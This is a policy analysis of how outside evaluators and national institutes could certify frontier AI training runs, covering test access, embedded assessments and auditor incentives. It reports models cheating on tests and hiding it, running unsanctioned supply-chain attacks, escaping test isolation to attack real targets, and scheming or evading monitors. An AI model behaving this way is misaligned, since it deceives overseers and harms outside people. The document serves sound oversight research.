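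Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study by Stein and colleagues of nine auditing regimes in other industries. In these regimes, governments or private firms they appoint tend to do more of the testing and judging of results when the risk is high and the information sensitive, though too much government involvement can make a regime less efficient. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that the two jobs are hard to separate, because interpreting a result can take detailed knowledge of how the test was built. A national institute that reads the results of a developer's test therefore needs the developer's design notes as well as the scores.

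Developers are best at elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, because they have inside knowledge and computing power. Outside testers can badly underestimate a model if they stop too early. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent could use in a test changed both its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

But developers miss things too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The centre's staff first thought that an attacker could not use the flaws. After further analysis, they combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

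### One model, three scores

A gate decision can depend on how the results are interpreted, even when nobody disputes what happened in the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the successes and failures to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

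METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for scoring such attempts. The last column of the table shows whether each horizon would pass a hypothetical gate that allows the next compute step if the horizon is below 15 hours.

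| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Decision on the estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Approve |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Refuse |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Refuse |

The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense if the test is meant to measure programming, because the model did not do the work. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate that ability, although finding a way to read the hidden tests is itself a skill that should worry a safety reviewer. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so the interval under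 this rule is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

Going by the estimates alone, our certifier would approve the larger run under the first rule and refuse it under the other two. A more cautious certifier might require the whole interval to be below 15 hours, and would then refuse under all three. So a gate's written standard has to specify both the scoring rule and how to treat uncertainty before anyone applies, because otherwise whoever marks the test effectively makes the decision.

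METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. A certifier who followed METR's judgment would probably have approved a larger run, but partly on evidence from the developer.

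METR found the model's misconduct somewhat reassuring. The cheating was fairly blatant, and OpenAI had caught and reported other incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A certifier at the next compute step would therefore need to investigate a lower rate of cheating before treating it as good news.

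UK AISI found in July that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, not only GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that in the institute's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models cheated unprompted, did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A certifier who looked only at the scores would miss the cheating, so somebody has to go through the records of what the model did.

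Independent evaluators and national institutes currently seem best able to interpret the results. METR published all three figures and explained why it trusted none of them, whereas a developer asking for permission to train a larger model would be tempted to lead with the 11.3-hour figure.

### What the UK institute found

The UK institute has produced the most detailed public results that do not come from developers. In September 2026 it published the results of a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already concluded from its own tests that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. The institute instead tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment.

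The institute gave GPT-6 Astra a security exercise inside a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack that nobody had sanctioned. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did it. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

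Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. One reviewer might count the asking as progress, while another might worry more that the model accepted an automated message as consent.

OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, though a thief with the weights could run the model without them.

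The institute's second major result of the autumn concerned Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the US security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks of this kind contained a route planted for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had none. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

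Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours, costing $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The institute listed many caveats. No human defenders were watching the network, and one set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made part of the test easier than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's security, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

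Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. The institute said that better software around the model, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve the results. And once a model passes a test every time, the test can no longer show how much more the model could do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the private security firm Irregular, describes challenges that use current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted weakness. Astra did much better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. A gate needs tests that the current model still partly fails, because otherwise a reviewer can only guess at the model's limits.

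### Tests that caused harm

Nobody has a good record of running such tests safely. In 2026 two developers, a private company, and a national institute each reported that models had acted against real targets on the internet during testing. The best-documented cases are in the table.

| Who ran the test | What happened | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The agents got out of a supposedly isolated test |
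| Anthropic | Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems | An outside partner's test environment had a live internet connection by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agents targeted real people and an open-source project | The institute had allowed internet access and had no monitoring built for the test |

The private company was a cybersecurity tester, and CyberScoop covered its report alongside the institute's. No international body has had such an accident, but none has done this kind of testing on a comparable scale.

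Anthropic reports that all four of its incidents occurred in evaluations that a single partner had built and another organisation was using. The instructions falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The same kind of failure can occur when an institute writes a test and a contractor runs it, or the reverse, unless somebody checks the whole set-up.

The UK institute's account is the most instructive because it explains the institute's own mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July comparison of two simulated networks, which involved 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented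 identities to persuade the maintainer, who refused to accept it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and because a real attacker would have it. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. OpenAI points out in its own account that no one had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and thought the attacks entirely unsurprising given that it had also removed the filters.

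The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has since been adding finer network access controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently.

These accidents suggest that it would be safer to run the most dangerous tests once, in a facility that all the parties have inspected, and to let each of them examine the complete record. The model under test would usually be one of the most capable in existence, with its safeguards removed. If a developer, an evaluator and two national institutes each ran the same attack test, the model would have four chances to reach the outside world instead of one.

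Examining the test records is a large job. When Anthropic searched its past tests for similar incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for any team of people to read, and Claude did the second check. But a certifier who uses one model to read another's records has to consider whether both have the same blind spots.

### Money, people and time

The United States seems to spend less on testing AI models than Britain does, though it has the most models to test. In an October 2026 opinion article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US centre at $15 million and that of the UK institute at nearly $90 million. They cite no government accounts for these figures, so both are best treated as approximate. They also report that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one.

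Running a test can cost much less than building it. Twelve median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, but building the network took five months of skilled work, and its successor will presumably have to be harder. Budgets therefore matter mainly because they pay for people who can design new tests as fast as the old ones become too easy. Tests that need a great deal of computing power are an exception, and Lee and Hedlin doubt that any US agency would have enough to run its own.

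Few people are competent to run these tests and read the results. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A determined government can still build a team fairly quickly. The UK institute recruited 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had more than 30 by that May. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites studies showing that auditors lack shared standards and tools and that the work is concentrated in well-resourced places.

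In China, many of the experts lack the authority that officials have. Lee and Hedlin write that some Chinese agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records. If State B in our example were China, it would have to bring officials and experts together before it could judge an American safety case or produce a convincing one of its own.

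Evaluators also need time, which developers control. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine Astra before its release but got four, NPR reports. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice. A gate could remove this pressure by making the developer wait until the tests were finished, but only if the law set a minimum testing period and the regulator resisted requests to shorten it.

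### What evaluators say they cannot show

Evaluators are fairly open about the limits of their methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Thurnherr's co-authors, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. Testing several cooperating agents introduces many more sources of variation than testing one model, so scores are harder to interpret.

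Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK institute named this as the main limitation of its work on Astra, since the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Astra's attack rate outside a simulation could be higher or lower than 29.2%. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. METR says that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

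A clean result is weak evidence for similar reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The UK institute based its supply-chain test partly on lessons from earlier incidents and found this method valuable, but it called detecting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown an urgent and open technical question.

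Mallen told NPR that testing now provides fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so for a long-term goal beyond it. This evidence helps a certifier decide whether the 10^25 model is safe to keep using.

The application, however, concerns the 10^26 model. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute reported in May that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling within months, but added that the evidence could not show how the rate would change or when AI would reach particular thresholds. The institute's own forecast for Zero Energy was wrong before the end of the year. For now, the reviewer at a gate would have to make the kind of prediction that the institute, the best-funded public evaluator, got wrong.

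## How much access to weights and records an evaluator needs

Evaluators could make better predictions if they saw more of the model and of how the developer trained it. Most can only send the model questions through an interface and read its answers, and they have days rather than weeks to do so. But more access would also give more people a chance to steal the model or learn how to build one.

### Degrees of access

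The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and matches each to a standard in the Code. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much a conclusion depends on the company's word.

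| What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | Level | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers through an interface | That a danger exists, if the model shows it | AL1 | Best practice |
| The same, with safeguards removed | Roughly how much the model could help someone who had got past them | AL1 | Best practice |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data | How much ability the earlier training had hidden | AL2 | State of the art |
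| The model's internal activity as it runs | Whether the model may be concealing an ability or a planted fault | AL3 | More innovative |
| Detailed training records and internal test reports | Where an ability or habit came from, and whether the developer's claims hold | AL3 | More innovative |
| Staff and live company systems | Whether the safeguards work in practice | Outside the three levels | None |

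An evaluator with only the public version of a model often cannot tell whether it is refusing to answer or doesn't know the answer, so finding no dangerous capabilities is weak evidence that the model has none. Access to a version without safeguards removes much of this doubt, as does the raw record of the model's reasoning. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and testing by questions alone has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

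Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. If a developer has trained the model to avoid questions about pathogens, some further training on biology texts may restore its ability to answer them, and a thief who had the weights could do the same training.

At AL2 the evaluator can also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the model gives a dangerous one-word answer 5% of the time. An evaluator would need to ask about 1,800 times to estimate that figure to within one percentage point, but one who can see the probabilities needs to ask only once. This works for short answers, but not for a task that takes an agent several hours.

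AL3 matters most when a model may be behaving well only because it has noticed the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside such a model, since its answers alone could look harmless. Evaluators can look for internal activity that accompanies lying or deliberate underperformance, and alter it to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from open models. No outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model as of January 2026, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues.

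Evaluators can do all of this without a copy of the weights. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and let evaluators study the model's internal activity through a controlled interface or at its offices.

One degree of access cannot replace another. Even an evaluator who has read all the training data will find it very hard to detect a backdoor by questioning the model. Deeper access also takes longer to use. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gate could allow the full 20 days before a 10^26 FLOP run starts, but not for a checkpoint in the middle of a twelve-day run.

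Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They suggest AL3 for models whose abilities have jumped and for decisions that depend on test results. Approving a training run with ten times the compute is such a decision, and it may well involve a model whose abilities have jumped. A gate would therefore require AL3, which was still untried on closed models at the start of 2026.

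### Why a test of the finished model can come too late

Testing the finished 10^26 model cannot prevent its creation. The model may also no longer show warning signs that were visible during training.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) makes this argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. A scheming model can pass a test of its final version if it misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. If either condition fails, testers can detect the scheming. The model's reasoning may be readable halfway through training but obscure by the end.

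Some relevant behaviour changes during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of reinforcement learning.

A developer can also erase a warning sign without meaning to. Suppose that midway through the 10^25 run, staff notice the model reasoning about how to please its grader. They add training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and the model stops writing about its grader. It may have lost the habit or only stopped writing about it, and evaluators testing the finished model might not be able to tell which. Apollo Research thinks each such fix can be reasonable, but that enough of them become hard to distinguish from training the model to look safe.

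Apollo proposes three kinds of inspection by outsiders:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the developer runs the evaluator's fixed set of tests on saved checkpoints and returns the results, or the evaluator questions the checkpoints directly, which allows follow-up.
- In a data inspection, the evaluator studies the examples, tasks and rewards used in training. This can show whether the developer was accidentally rewarding the model for scheming.
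- In a process review, the developer keeps a log of each problem it noticed and what it did in response, and shares the log with the evaluator.

Checkpoint evaluations are the easiest to start, and they need not delay a release because they can run during training. A process review would reveal fewer secrets than a data inspection, but nobody yet knows how many repairs are too many.

Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain. Researchers have not yet seen a scheming model emerge on its own, so they cannot be sure how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also plans to carry out these inspections itself, which gives it an interest in their adoption. The case for checkpoints rests on more than scheming, though, and UK AISI also favors testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training overtakes the previous best.

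By the time a developer applies to move to a larger compute step, the 10^25 run is over, so an evaluator can examine it only if the developer kept the checkpoints and the log. The permit for each compute step should therefore require the developer to keep both for the next application. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could delete them without breaking any rule.

### Embedded assessments

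Evaluators still get checkpoints and logs through the developer. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company, usually in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe two early examples.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, so the monitors ignored it. They also missed every agent started by another agent, a fault that Anthropic fixed within a day of hearing about it. METR considered the flaw in the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model through an interface would not have revealed either fault, because both were in the company's systems.

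In the other assessment, after the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They could not question the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. So evaluators may not have full access even when they work inside the company.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues organise their proposal around seven questions.

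| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own agents; controls on what those agents can reach; alignment of models during and after training | All three at least, with more areas later |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
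| When should they investigate? | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | As they go, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change |
| On what terms? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
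| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | The senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Their minimum of three areas reflects a concern about what developers do with models before release. A company's most capable models increasingly write its code and help train later models, sometimes with access to weights or the controls for starting training runs. A 10^26 model would probably begin this work long before outside customers used it.

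The developer would give evaluators any extra information they requested unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain. It could remove sensitive material from a published report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. It would also publish its response to the report, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

The proposal needs some changes to work at a gate. A developer could complete seven twelve-day runs between two quarterly reports, so embedded evaluators would need to report a serious problem the same day to whoever signs off the run. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want unresolved concerns to reach a government body eventually, but think this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. The licence could require this at a gate.

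Compulsory access would also remove an incentive to refuse evaluators. A company that hosts them voluntarily may create damaging evidence against itself. A US court, for example, once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that refuses evaluators avoids this risk, but if every applicant had to host them, careful companies would no longer carry it alone.

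Other industries already accept inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list checking limits on training compute as a possible later use of embedded evaluators. An evaluator on site could confirm that a run had stopped at an agreed checkpoint of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then test that checkpoint before the run resumed.

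### The risk of theft

A thief could reach a model through any person, account or building with access to it. If each outside organisation with access had a hypothetical 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak among five organisations would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.98^5). The calculation shows why developers worry about the number of testers as well as the carelessness of any one of them.

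*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It identifies seven risks of outside testing: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, evasion of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the test. Any of these could put a weapon in the wrong hands. The report rates each risk for six types of access, from simply asking the model questions to accessing its training data and computing infrastructure, so that a developer can match its protections to the test.

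Their remedies are technical, procedural or contractual, and they make the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each. The remedies follow familiar principles of computer security. Evaluators should get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and everyone should plan as though an attacker had already got in. In practice, this can mean accounts that expire automatically, developer-owned laptops, a log of every file opened, and a confidentiality agreement.

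How well such measures work depends on what a thief wants. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as a better training method. Weights are the first kind. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would take over three years to copy over a connection limited to ten kilobytes a second. But network controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering a training method. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, which protects much less when the evaluator works for a rival government.

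Hurel and colleagues leave access by government regulators out of their study, which is a serious gap for an international gate. They worry about state-backed spies, but State B's examiners would have permission to enter. A smaller reservation is that Google supported the project, and a developer might prefer tighter controls.

More access does not always increase the risk of theft, though. Remote testers often log in over the internet with credentials that someone could steal, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that a supervised room at the developer's office can be safer. At a gate, one well-guarded room that several evaluators use in turn would probably be better than separate copies or logins at each institute.

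### How a sealed test could work

Evaluators have secrets too. If a developer saw the questions, it could train its model to do well on them, and questions about weapons may be classified. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the task of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". One way to achieve it uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data in its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. A test could go as follows:

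1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only a fixed set of results. Both inspect the code and compute its hash, which would change if anyone altered the program.
2. An operator starts the program inside the enclave.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement containing the hash of the program it is running. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with its own.
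4. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the questions in the same way. Each releases its decryption key only to that enclave.
5. The program runs the test and gives both sides the agreed results, with a hash of the weights.
6. The program deletes the weights and the questions.

A hash of the weights lets a certifier check later that the developer is still using the model it submitted, but does not show that this was the developer's best model.

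Enclaves were not ready for this in January 2026. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, the tools probably had to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. All the parties still had to be online at the same time. Size is part of the difficulty because a terabyte of weights would fill at least thirteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, and the protection has to cover all the chips and the traffic between them. No outside evaluator had yet run an AL3 test of a closed frontier model, sealed or not.

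Apollo Research suggests a simpler method that would protect only the developer's data. An evaluator could send the developer instructions for an AI model to search the training data for signs of scheming, and receive only scores in return. But the developer would see the instructions and could falsify the scores. Apollo also expects that improving the instructions will almost certainly require some access to the raw data.

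Sealed tests have a similar weakness, because they hide the evidence evaluators need when something odd happens. METR examined what GPT-5.6 Sol had done and discovered that it was cheating. A sealed program that returned only a score might have reported a time horizon of 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on its scoring rule, and nobody outside would have known why. The program could also release transcripts of suspicious attempts, but the more it releases, the more each side learns about the other's secrets. It seems best to use sealed tests for well-understood dangers with fixed questions and leave exploratory testing to people who can see the model at work.

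### What A, B and the international body could each receive

For the application to train a 10^26 model, the parties could divide access to the 10^25 model as follows.

| Certifier | Access to the 10^25 model | Access to records and staff | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's institute | AL3 at the developer's offices, including saved checkpoints | Training data, the log of repairs, staff and live monitoring systems | Whether the safety case is an accurate account of the earlier run |
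| International body | Sealed tests that it helps to write, and disputed transcripts that its staff read on site | Compute records, and the log with training methods removed | Whether A tested the declared model by the agreed procedure |
| State B's institute | Its own secret questions in a sealed test | None directly | How the model scores on the dangers that B chose |

A's institute can have the most access because the developer is already subject to A's laws and A's government has little reason to give the developer's secrets to B. Embedded evaluators could do much of the work on the institute's behalf. But the institute needs the power to demand this access, which the British and American institutes lack.

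The international body's staff would be in an intermediate position. They could work under rules like those for nuclear inspectors, which let a state refuse individual inspectors, accompany them during visits and limit them to agreed points in a facility. A would still have to accept that an inspector who reads a transcript from a dangerous test may remember it.

B would get the narrowest access but would have real control over its own test. A's developer could not train the model to pass B's questions without having seen them. The program could load a version without safeguards, so B would find out whether the model can help design a weapon but could not use it to design one. B could also look for hidden abilities by sending its own training data, which the program would use to fine-tune the model inside the enclave.

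However, B could not rule out scheming, because it would see neither the checkpoints nor the log. If B's score were much worse than A's, B could ask that the international staff read the transcripts and question the model further. A might refuse, to protect its developer, and B would then have to decide whether a bad score it could not investigate was enough reason to object to the run.

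## Conflicts of interest in each kind of certifier

State A's government may want its developer to have the 10^26 FLOP model, so State B has as much reason to distrust a good score from A's institute as a bad one. The other certifiers also have interests, and some would gain from refusing to certify.

| Certifier | What it may gain by approving the run | What it may gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
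| Developer | A larger model and a lead over competitors | Little, unless the model would also sell badly |
| Paid evaluator | The next contract, and continued access to the developer's models | A name for strictness, and fees for retesting |
| National institute | A national lead, and better products for its government to buy | Protection from blame after an accident |
| International body | Goodwill from the members whose money and votes it needs | A longer life, if its main job is to police a halt |

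The gains from approval are the bigger worry, because they arrive immediately and the developer will press for them. Even an honest certifier may give way, since an auditor who has worked with a client for years may come to see things as the client does. Changing how auditors get their work and pay would do little good if this bias is just human nature, but an Indian experiment on pollution provides the best evidence that it can do a lot of good.

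### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

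Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system, and for the rest the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
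2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew the odds.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

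Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, but the rechecks found only 19% in that range.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. So the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors, and changing auditors' incentives can reduce their bias.

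Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water, and almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was less than 50% over. Honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to have consequences, which is a reason to give the certifier at a compute gate the power to refuse.

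Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the assignments. Plants pay a fixed fee.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They think the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would do little if lenient auditors still attracted more clients. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped just as the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also warn that rechecking staff might start colluding with auditors over time.

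A compute gate differs from a pollution audit in ways that affect each part of the package. If A's three developers make three to six applications a year, rechecking 20% of them would mean about one a year, so it would be better to recheck a random 20% of the tests within every application. Firms would have to be randomly assigned within their specialties, or a cybersecurity firm might end up testing a model's knowledge of pathogens.

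The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's auditors and rechecking staff used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that someone had cheated or cut corners. But national institutes have obtained different scores from the same AI model for honest reasons. A bonus could work for a fixed set of questions with agreed marking, but not for judging whether a 10^26 model would be safe, because nobody knows the right answer when the reviewer has to give one.

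### How AI evaluators get their money

As in the old system in Gujarat, AI developers today decide which outside evaluators get access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and some of the people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs required skills against potential bias. An evaluator that studies only unreleased models depends on developers for access,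 so a developer that has never paid it can still punish it by denying it access.

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators in the company. Accenture already had a partnership with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

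Days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and offer no reward that depends on what they find.
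2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with the company.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. The developer may remove only material that would harm certain interests, such as security, privacy or intellectual property, and has limited time to do it.
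4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators, for instance by suing them, and evaluators can count on funding even after an unflattering result.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff.

Accenture's partnership seems to break the first condition. METR's free computing does not, as long as it doesn't depend on the findings, although METR recognises that it might influence the relationship. The signatories would still let a developer choose its evaluators and pay them directly, and they don't settle where the guaranteed funding would come from. The Forum is an industry group of evaluators, and several signatories run organisations that would benefit from more embedding, but the conditions mostly restrict both evaluators and developers.

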